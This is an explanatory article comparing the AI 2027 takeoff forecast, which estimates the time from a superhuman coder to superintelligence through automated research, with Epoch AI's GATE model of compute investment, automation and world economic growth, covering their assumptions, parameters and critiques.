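# AI 2027's takeoff forecast and Epoch AI's GATE model compared

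## What each model was built to forecast

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating some important work to far exceeding humans. Two groups published quantitative models of a takeoff within weeks of each other in the spring of 2025. One is the takeoff forecast that accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about a company whose AI systems take over its research. The other is GATE, a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. In the takeoff forecast, AI goes from expert programming to surpassing humans at every kind of intellectual work in about a year. In GATE, at its median settings, AI cannot do every job until about 2034, but world output grows at unprecedented rates well before then.

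### The two projects

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). A superhuman coder is AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. ASI is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 because that is when the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, builds one. A separate forecast covers how likely that date is. They estimate how many years human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to ASI unaided, and then how much faster the work would go with AI doing more and more of it.

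Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the company's training compute fixed throughout, so it never trains an AI with more compute than it used for the superhuman coder. They concentrate on software because its feedback loop is tighter than hardware's. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train its next AI, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. They are testing whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which better software alone accelerates AI progress.

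*GATE*, published by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues in March 2025, a month before AI 2027, starts from the whole economy and models how investment, work and growth would change if AI's abilities depended on the computing power behind it. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Economists call a quantity endogenous when the model itself determines it, as GATE does with investment in AI. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more of the tasks that people now do, the added AI labour raises world output, and part of that output becomes new investment. An imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, allocates all the world's output and computing power to maximise welfare.

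Epoch AI released GATE with an interactive version that lets users change the assumptions and compare the results. In its launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI hopes that open assumptions will make the debate over AI's economic effects more transparent. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, found several of its cost assumptions controversial but valued it as "a starting point to argue about".

Both projects draw on Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which used economic modelling to predict the course of a takeoff. GATE extends Davidson's framework towards the automation of the wider economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow his treatment of diminishing returns to research, but they prefer to forecast specific levels of capability one by one, and they are wary of relying too heavily on mathematical models to predict qualitative jumps in performance.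 Erdil and colleagues rely more on an aggregate measure, arguing that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as computing power adjusted for better software.

### Compute, software and automated work

Compute is computing power, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when the GATE paper appeared, can do about 10^15 FLOP a second. The paper starts from the largest training run its authors knew of, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. One H100 running at full speed would take almost 1,600 years to do that many.

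Programmers also keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. Software efficiency is how much useful work one unit of physical compute yields with current algorithms. The studies that Erdil and colleagues cite found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 to 16 months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so if a new algorithm halves the operations that a result requires, a company with the same chips has twice the effective compute. A software gain improves every existing chip at once, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips.

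Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that effective compute is a simplification. GATE treats a technique that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability as the same kind of gain as one that makes a new ability possible. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the gains from new abilities are large and that standard measurements undercount them.

AI developers use compute for training, the long computation in which a system learns from data, and for inference, which is running the trained system. They need to train a system only once because they can copy it as often as they like, but running it uses compute every time. Both uses need the same chips, so developers have to divide the chips between training a more capable AI and running more copies of it at once. GATE measures those copies in digital workers, the number of humans who would do the same amount of a task.

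GATE models the economy as a fixed range of tasks, including physical ones, which differ in how much effective compute AI needs to do them. A task counts as automated once AI is able to do it in place of a person. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start of 2025, and the share rises as training runs grow. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead focus on AI research inside one company, which they split into carrying out experiments and choosing which ones to run. A superhuman coder takes over carrying out the experiments, while human scientists still do most of the choosing.

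World output, or gross world product, is the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. GATE starts it at $110 trillion. In recent history it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. Explosive growth usually means growth above 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years.

### The research law

Neither model can do without an assumption about how research effort turns into better technology. Erdil and colleagues use a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and they apply it to software and to chips separately:

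growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−φ) × input^λ

Efficiency grows faster when more research goes in, and more slowly as efficiency itself rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster efficiency grows when research input increases. With λ at 0.5, doubling the input makes efficiency grow about 1.4 times as fast. When λ is below one, doubling the input less than doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

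The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If φ is 0.5, doubling efficiency means that the same research effort then makes it grow only about 0.7 times as fast. Economists call this "fishing out" because researchers find the easy ideas first. A negative φ would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. GATE's default values of φ are positive for both chips and software.

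Suppose research input doubles every time efficiency doubles. If the exponents λ and φ are both 0.5, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows at a constant rate. Growth speeds up on its own if λ is larger than φ, and slows if λ is smaller. The outcome therefore depends as much on whether input keeps pace with efficiency as on the size of the exponents. In GATE, the input is money spent on research, and the social planner decides how much to spend. In the takeoff forecast, the input is research labour, and better AI adds to that labour, so input rises with each improvement.

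Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total labour ever spent on AI algorithms brings a fixed number of doublings in the value of an AI's own research work. Jones's law has the same form when λ is one, with each doubling of total effort producing 1/φ doublings of efficiency. The quantity that improves differs slightly, since GATE's software efficiency measures how much a unit of compute can do, while the takeoff forecast measures how good the AI is as a researcher.

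### Two quantities called takeoff

Takeoff can mean the speed at which AI's abilities improve or the speed at which the economy grows. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the first. They track a series of capability levels and, between levels, a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with humans alone. They give no figure for world output. Output is a main result of GATE, which represents AI's ability only as the share of tasks AI can do, up to a maximum of 100%.

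AI capabilities and world output can grow at very different speeds. An AI far better than any scientist adds little to world output while it works on research problems in one company's data centre. Output can also surge while AI still cannot do many of the things people do, provided that it supplies enormous amounts of labour for the rest. This happens in GATE's default scenario, where world output grows by 23% in 2027, years before AI can do every task. That figure startled the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. GATE therefore forecasts slower progress in AI capabilities than AI 2027 does, but still forecasts explosive economic growth.

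| | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Superhuman coder, assumed for March 2027 | World economy at the start of 2025 |
| End point | ASI | AI able to do every economic task |
| Date of end point | April 2028 (median; 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100) | About 2034 at median settings |
| Compute | Training compute fixed | Grows with investment, which may exceed 10% of world output |
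| Growth of world output | Not modelled | 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year during automation |

The takeoff forecast's one year and GATE's nine years are not directly comparable because they start at different points. The takeoff forecast starts when AI already does all the coding at a leading company, and GATE starts more than two years earlier. Their central end dates are about six years apart and mark different events. ASI requires performance far above the best humans, but only in cognitive work. Full automation in GATE requires AI only to match people, but in physical work as well.

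### How far the authors stand behind the numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast their dates on the assumption that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Epoch AI does not present GATE's dates as its own forecast. In the model's documentation, it calls them conditional forecasts, which depend on the choice of equations as well as the parameter values. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the broad dynamics of automation and considers the specific numbers much less reliable. It also expects GATE to predict poorly near and after full automation, because training compute has almost no use in the model once AI can do everything that people do.

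By default, GATE's social planner assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development as soon as the simulation starts. Epoch AI's launch post calls this unrealistic and traces such results to the assumption that AI can replace any worker without robots or other equipment. GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including it would raise growth further. The program searches for the planner's best plan by trial and improvement, and the search fails for some settings. Epoch AI therefore advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and check whether the result persists. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (Epoch AI, 2026) still listed calibration with real-world data among the work needed before GATE could produce realistic predictions.

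In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that the takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They consider this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation. They lacked the time to each estimate every input independently, so some estimates are Kokotajlo's and others are Lifland's. They say the overall forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

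AI 2027's takeoff forecast has a median of about one year, with a very wide range. It gives at least a one-in-ten chance that ASI would arrive after 2100 if training compute never grew. The range leaves out uncertainty about the progress multiplier at each capability level, which the simulation treats as a known number. The forecast lists this omission among its limitations. At the end of December 2025, the forecasters announced a revamped model of both timelines and takeoff.

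## AI 2027: automated research inside one lab

The April 2025 takeoff forecast follows OpenBrain through four levels of AI capability, from the superhuman coder to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the time from each level to the next by dividing the time that unaided human researchers would need by the speedup from AI. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating those two numbers.

### Four levels of capability

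To count as a superhuman coder (SC), an AI must on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than an AI company's best coder. An agent that thinks no faster than a person would still meet this condition if it finished the tasks in a thirtieth of the time. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many such agents as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because they expect AI companies to spend about that share on automated research by the time an SC exists. The agents' expertise must also be varied enough to match top coders in other specialities.

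The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions for the whole job of the best human AI researcher. That job requires research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and working out what the results mean. Running about 200,000 copies of a SAR would take 5% of the compute that the forecasters project for OpenBrain in 2027. They equate these copies to 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans.

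The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is as fast and as numerous as a SAR but far more skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland require it to be twice as far above the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the median. If the best researcher is worth three median researchers, a SIAR must be worth 3 × 3 = 9 of the best. ASI must meet a similar standard in every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in the whole field instead of one company.

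### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland define human-only time as how long a company that has just built the first AI at one level would take to reach the next if its researchers could not use that AI to speed up research. The number of researchers, the chips and the limit on training compute stay the same. Human-only time includes diminishing returns, because the researchers use up the easier ideas first.

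The progress multiplier compares the company with and without AI help at the same moment. If one week with AI brings as much progress in algorithms as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier accounts for scarce compute, which limits how many experiments even very fast workers can run. It leaves out diminishing returns because the estimate of how long the work would take humans alone already includes them. Lifland explained in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that both versions of the company face problems of the same difficulty, so it is legitimate to divide one rate of progress by the other.

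| Level | Progress multiplier at this level | Human-only time to the next level (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years, if not zero |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | | |

### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their estimate of four years by asking what the first superhuman coder (SC) might still lack to be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They give a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, because people have often misjudged which skills are hard to automate, and an AI that codes as well as the best engineers may already have the skills of a great scientist.

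AI 2027 gives a 55% chance that the coder merely lacks the right training. OpenBrain could then build new training tasks, such as replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. If those tasks need no more compute than the coder's training did (25%), human engineers would take about two years to build them. If the tasks need much more compute (30%), perhaps because they involve large teams of agents on long projects, OpenBrain could not simply buy it. Its researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms, which the forecasters expect to take about five years, with a range of 2 to 15.

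The remaining 30% covers a scientific obstacle, such as needing to learn from far less data than current methods require. The estimate for this case is also about five years, because AI researchers have overcome many comparable barriers within the past decade. The forecasters summarise all the nonzero cases with a single distribution with a median of four years.

The four-year estimate assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. AI 2027's takeoff forecast argues that most obstacles serious enough to put a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) out of reach in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder that March. The estimate therefore applies to a world in which progress has already been fast, and a company that built its first superhuman coder in 2035 might face a longer gap before reaching SAR.

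Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the coder's multiplier by supposing that it speeds up coding about 100-fold. Research as a whole speeds up much less, since experiments take as long to run as before and people still have to decide what to try next. The forecasters multiply five effects. The largest, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from moving compute between projects. A company normally spreads its chips over several teams because a single team would leave many of them idle while it wrote code. When writing code takes almost no time, the most promising team can use all the chips.

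Running smaller experiments where they suffice contributes a factor of 1.2 to 2. Cutting waste contributes the same range, as agents find bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed runs early. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The forecasters also include a factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product of all the factors is 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The forecasters lower it to 5, partly because the same method gives an implausible answer for the SAR.

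### What a fully automated lab gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject that answer, 417, as implausibly high. They rely on two other estimates, one built from polls and one from interviews.

The poll-based estimate begins with OpenBrain's existing researchers working 30 times faster. Each would have only a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of the usual speed with a tenth of the compute. The forecasters lower this to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, who depend more on large experiments. For a thirtieth of the compute they arrive at 22%, which turns a thirtyfold speedup into one of about 7. (Their formula actually comes to 26%, or nearly 8 times, but the error is small beside the uncertainty of a six-person poll.)

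They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by roughly 0.5 for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. The factor of 2.5 comes from their own survey of eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median respondent thought that a company whose staff all matched its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff all matched its median employee. A real company already has some of its best people, so the forecasters credit the SAR with half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

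The other estimate draws on Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a speedup of about 5 in overall AI progress, with a range of 1.5 to 20. They double the 5 because about half of recent progress has come from more training compute, which their multiplier excludes. They also multiply by 2.5 because a SAR matches the best researcher rather than the average one. This gives 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

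The forecasters were surprised at how closely the two estimates agreed, and settled on 25. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Without that factor, both would be about 10. Forethought also cautions that the interviewers found their subjects through professional networks, and that the answers probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

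Most of those interviewees said progress was limited mainly by the time experiments take to run. The evidence is mixed on how strict this limit is. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one model, companies could substitute research labour for compute. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI systems, labour and compute were complements, so extra labour would achieve little without extra compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast falls between these results. Their fully automated lab has 900 times the labour, counting both speed and numbers, but before any gain in skill it progresses only about 20 times as fast.

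### Beyond the best human researcher

Nobody has seen an AI do research far better than any human, so the forecasters extrapolate from differences between people for the two later gaps. They use Davidson's rule of diminishing returns, where r is the number of times the value of an AI's research work doubles each time total research labour doubles.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to match OpenBrain's median researcher shortly before the superhuman coder arrives, because excellent coding makes up for mediocre research taste. They estimate that the field will by then have accumulated about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and that humans would need about five more years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25, to reach a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Total effort would therefore grow from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

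By definition, the distance from SAR to SIAR is twice as great on a logarithmic scale. If r stays constant, total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

Subtracting the 15 years already spent leaves 19 years. The forecasters assume that the gap from SIAR to ASI is about 1.5 times as large as the gap from SAR to SIAR. Most of it consists of further improvement over human experts in AI research, and the rest consists of extending the AI's skill to every other cognitive task. Applying the same rule to these central values gives about 80 more years of human research. The median across their simulations, which vary the inputs, is 95 years.

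The five-year estimate also implies a value for r. The forecasters assume that the step from median researcher to SAR speeds up progress about fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. Total effort grew by only 0.6 of a doubling, so r is about 4. The 19-year figure does not depend on that value, only on the assumption that r stays constant across the gap. For the gap from SIAR to ASI, the forecasters did not expect r to stay the same, so they raised the assumed distance from 1.25 to 1.5 times the previous distance. The size of r matters for the takeoff as a whole because AI is doing the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce then improves faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if r is below 1.

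A value of 4 is high compared with other estimates. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their disagreement with Davidson mainly to how they account for new capabilities. Davidson starts from how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new AI, and sometimes no amount would be enough. They suggest, for example, that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new capabilities, but they consider that too little.

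Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separately estimated the returns to research effort for capability, measured by the share of research tasks that AI can do, and for efficiency, measured by how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability estimate gives Kokotajlo and Lifland some support, but in Tadepalli's model a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. This is because a lab needs both AI that can do the research tasks and enough AI labour to do them all, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Efficiency is the likelier constraint because its estimate is only just above 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In this model, Kokotajlo and Lifland could be right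 about large capability gains but wrong about the explosion.

The last two multipliers also draw on the survey of eight people, so three of the four rest partly on those people's opinions about how much their colleagues differ. The median respondent thought that differences in research taste alone would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A SIAR is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is roughly 10, so the forecasters raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. For ASI they apply a further factor of 8, which they reduced from about 18 to allow for falling returns.

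### From human years to calendar months

The multiplier grows while the AI crosses each gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that they interpolate it "exponentially", which means that it rises by equal ratios, not by equal amounts. That could mean equal ratios for each month that passes or for each step of progress made. Their published results fit steps of progress. When OpenBrain is halfway from SC to SAR, for example, the multiplier is about 11, because 5 to 11 and 11 to 25 are the same proportional rise. The calendar time for a gap is then

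calendar time = T × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

where T is the human-only time, m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the gap from SC to SAR, this is 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.40 years.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time by the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
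| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |
| Total | 118 years | | 0.86 years | |

OpenBrain takes a little over ten months to do research that would take humans 118 years. The gap that would take humans longest takes OpenBrain the least time, because the multiplier grows faster than the human-only time. The simulated median for the first gap is below 0.40 years because 15% of the simulations skip it. If the multiplier instead rose by the same ratio each month, the three gaps would take 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, and the last two figures would not match the published medians.

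| Level | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (starting assumption) | | March 2027 |
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

Ten months after March 2027 is January 2028, but the median date for ASI is April 2028. The dates differ because medians do not add up when some outcomes are very long. A gap between milestones can last decades longer than its median but only a few months less, so one slow gap is enough to make a simulation late. Lifland told AXRP about the same effect in his later forecasts, where two milestones had median dates three years apart although the median time between them was only 1.25 years.

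In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the scenario reaches ASI four months before the forecast's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after settling the scenario's dates, and they find the two sets of dates almost equally plausible. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, estimated in 2026 that real progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. That comparison covers only the period before the superhuman coder, so it doesn't test the takeoff.

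The takeoff forecast also includes estimates from four professionals at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, who expected a slower takeoff. Their combined median for the time from SC to SAR was 0.55 years. Three of them also forecast the time from SAR to SIAR, with a combined median of one year, more than three times as long as in the simulation. They thought humans alone would need 11.5 years for that step, compared with the 19 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, so they evidently expected AI to speed up research much less.

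### Why software could move this fast

The best argument for the approach is that software has a fast feedback loop, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues focus on software for the same reason. They also estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. An increase that large would make little difference only if research had very severe bottlenecks.

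Software gains still take time to apply, because a company has to train an AI with the new algorithm. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, while the last gap in the forecast is only two months. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain largely avoids the delay by continuing to train its existing AI instead of starting again. When AI Futures Project included the training needed to apply software gains in a later forecasting model, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

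Some critics invoke Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. They argue that if 10% of research work cannot be automated, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. A lab that picks experiments twice as valuable makes twice the progress, even if each experiment takes as long as before.

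This reply and the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 both depend on the assumption that research taste can improve a great deal. The forecasters believe that taste could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans. They see no sign of a ceiling among top researchers and no reason why human intelligence should be near the limit. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed disagreed, saying that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could become. Another suspected that a small share of experiments yields most of the value, which would leave more to gain from choosing well.

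Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI Futures Project reports that early results from P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste, have since led him to expect slightly faster improvement.

### Judgement and the wide range

The main objection to the forecast is that its long human-only times and large multipliers are judgements that nobody can yet check. Lifland accepts much of this. He told AXRP that the human-only times were rougher than the multipliers and probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the values, and Lifland extrapolated the rest from those.

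The results are sensitive to these choices. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a case in which humans need ten years, not five, to get from the median researcher to a SAR. Their rule then gives 60 human-only years instead of 19 for the gap from SAR to SIAR, and about 560 instead of 80 for the gap from SIAR to ASI. With the first gap and all the multipliers unchanged, takeoff lasts more than two years instead of ten months. Halving every multiplier would also double the length of takeoff.

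The forecasters reply that the evidence is so thin that they have to rely on judgement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents their revised model with a slower median takeoff, they add that a model makes their assumptions explicit, so critics can replace the ones they reject. This is a good reason to publish a model, but a much weaker reason to trust a median of one year over a median of three.

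Their own range for ASI, from June 2027 to after 2100, is wide enough to include both a takeoff of three months and one that stalls for the rest of the century. The late end comes from the way diminishing returns compound. If humans need one year to get from the median researcher to a SAR, the gap from SAR to SIAR takes them 2.3 years. If they need 25 years, it takes nearly 400. At the forecast's multipliers, even 380 human-only years shrink to about six on the calendar, which fits the upper date of 2034 for a SIAR. (The forecasters give 56 years at one point, apparently a slip for 5.6.)

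The upper estimate for the gap from SIAR to ASI is a million years of human-only research, which would still take well over a thousand years at those multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this figure is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically before ASI if training compute never grew. The range would be even wider if they had also varied the multipliers, since their preferred estimates for the SAR's multiplier alone run from 5 to 139.

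## GATE: how investment becomes compute and automated work

In AI 2027, OpenBrain improves its AI with a fixed amount of training compute. In GATE, AI improves when the social planner uses more effective compute to train it, and every source of effective compute costs money. Two of GATE's three modules cover how investment enables AI to do tasks, and the third covers what AI's work adds to world output.

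### Chips, better chips and better software

The planner can divide AI investment among chips, research into better chips and research into better software. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2025 the world was spending $200 billion a year on chips, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. These are rough figures. For hardware research, Epoch AI began with the $17.5 billion that Intel spent in 2022 and assumed about a hundred firms with steadily smaller budgets. For software, it assumed 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each.

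A dollar spent on chips buys about 10^18 FLOP a year. Epoch AI bases this on the H100, which costs around $40,000 and can do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. This is the list price, before the extra cost of expanding quickly.

Hardware research increases the compute that each dollar will buy later. Hardware efficiency follows Jones's law and initially grows by 27.5% a year. The exponent on research spending, λ, is only 0.14, so doubling the budget raises that growth rate to 30%. Epoch AI derives the exponent from Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data on how extra labour affected progress. It then lowers the value because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending.

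Research gets harder as chips improve, and Epoch AI also caps hardware efficiency at 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting level. The cap reflects physical limits on the energy efficiency of today's chip technology. As chips approach the cap, their growth rate falls in proportion to the share of those five orders of magnitude that remains. Once chips are ten times better, four of the five remain, which cuts the growth rate by 20%, and the harder research cuts it by a further 16%. Chips would then improve by about 18% a year on the original budget. Software research follows the same law with different parameters, and software efficiency starts by growing 70% a year.

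### Software gains reach every chip

The stock of effective compute grows with better software and new chips, and shrinks as old chips fail:

change in effective compute = software growth rate × existing effective compute − 30% of existing effective compute + effective compute of new chips

Suppose the world's chips provide 100 units of compute a year and the planner buys another 50. Chip failures remove 30 of the original units, leaving 120. If chips had become twice as good just before the purchase, the same money would have bought 100 new units at list price, for a total of 170. If software had become twice as good instead, all 120 units would do twice as much work, equivalent to 240 units.

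The 30% comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed, although replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. At 30% a year, about a third of a batch of chips still works after three years, so the planner has to keep buying chips just to hold the stock constant.

In a review for Epoch AI, Golub praises this difference between hardware and software as realistic and central to the economics of investment. Golub knows of no earlier model that includes it.

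### Why compute cannot jump

Chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised machines and materials. Anyone who wants a great deal of compute quickly therefore has to pay far more than the list price. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

cost = V × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a)

V is what the existing stock would cost at list price, and x is the compute added in a year as a share of that stock. The timescale a is 2 years and the exponent χ (chi) is 4. If the planner adds compute equal to 100% of the stock in one year, x is 1 and the cost is

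V × (3^4 − 1) ÷ 8 = 10V

The same compute would cost V at list price, so the planner pays ten times as much. Adding 300% would cost 3V at list price but 300V in GATE, a hundred times as much.

If the stock is the 10^28 FLOP a year that GATE makes available for running AI at the start of 2025, it would cost $10 billion at list price.

| Compute added in a year | Cost at list price | Cost in GATE | Ratio |
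|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.3 |
| 30% | $3 billion | $7 billion | 2.3 |
| 100% | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 |
| 300% | $30 billion | $3 trillion | 100 |

Even replacing the 30% of chips that fail each year costs more than twice the list price. The $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates for actual chip spending would add about 128% to this stock in a year. (The stock is uncertain, because Epoch AI cut other researchers' estimates of the world's AI compute by about a factor of ten to get it. With a stock ten times larger, $200 billion would add only about 50%.)

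*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner in GATE's default run invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. If all of it went on chips, it would add about 545% to the compute stock, so 125 times the money would buy only about four times as much new compute. Investing another $25 trillion in each of the next two years would add about 350% in the second year and 250% in the third. The percentages fall because the stock has grown, even though chips also improve by 27.5% a year.

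The adjustment cost also widens the gap between hardware and software gains. Chips that are twice as good halve the cost of a given expansion, but the cost still rises steeply with the size of the expansion. With $200 billion to spend, a planner would get only 26% more new compute from the better chips, while software that is twice as good would double the whole compute stock.

Epoch AI has better evidence for the timescale than for the exponent. For the timescale, it cites John VerWey (2021), who studied 635 chip-factory projects and found that factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. It chose the exponent by judgement, using 2 for ordinary equipment and buildings, as economists usually do. It assumes that chips are much harder to scale and considers exponents from 3 to 5 plausible for them. Over that range, adding 300% of the stock in a year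 would cost between 19 and 560 times the list price.

Golub finds these assumptions controversial and asks Epoch AI to explain the reasoning behind the formula. One of the documentation's examples is also wrong. Epoch AI says that in a milder case, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, a buyer who spends as much in a year as the whole stock is worth would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs, but the formula gives 27%. At the default settings for chips, the loss would be 63%.

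Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, raises the more basic problem that AI might substantially speed up chip factory construction by automating it, or eventually bypass the existing supply chain altogether. He considers this one of the most important questions about takeoff, but in GATE the exponent and the timescale stay the same however capable AI becomes.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom doubled the compute it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. The third quarter's shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, which at full speed could do about 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year, six times the running compute GATE starts with. This shows that a supplier can double its output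 within months even if construction takes two years. However, Broadcom may have taken factory capacity from other chip designers, so its growth doesn't establish how steeply costs rise for the whole world.

GATE also caps compute, because chips give off heat. Epoch AI sets the cap at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, assuming that computing could use energy equal to 1% of what the Earth gives off. Full automation needs far less compute, so the cap hardly matters until long after that.

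### Training AI or running it

Each year the planner divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it. GATE has only one training run, which continues throughout the simulation and receives all the training compute in the world. Real developers train many separate models. Epoch AI argues that this makes little difference, partly because most training compute already goes into a few very large runs. Training compute also grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. If it grows fivefold every year, the most recent year supplies 80%.

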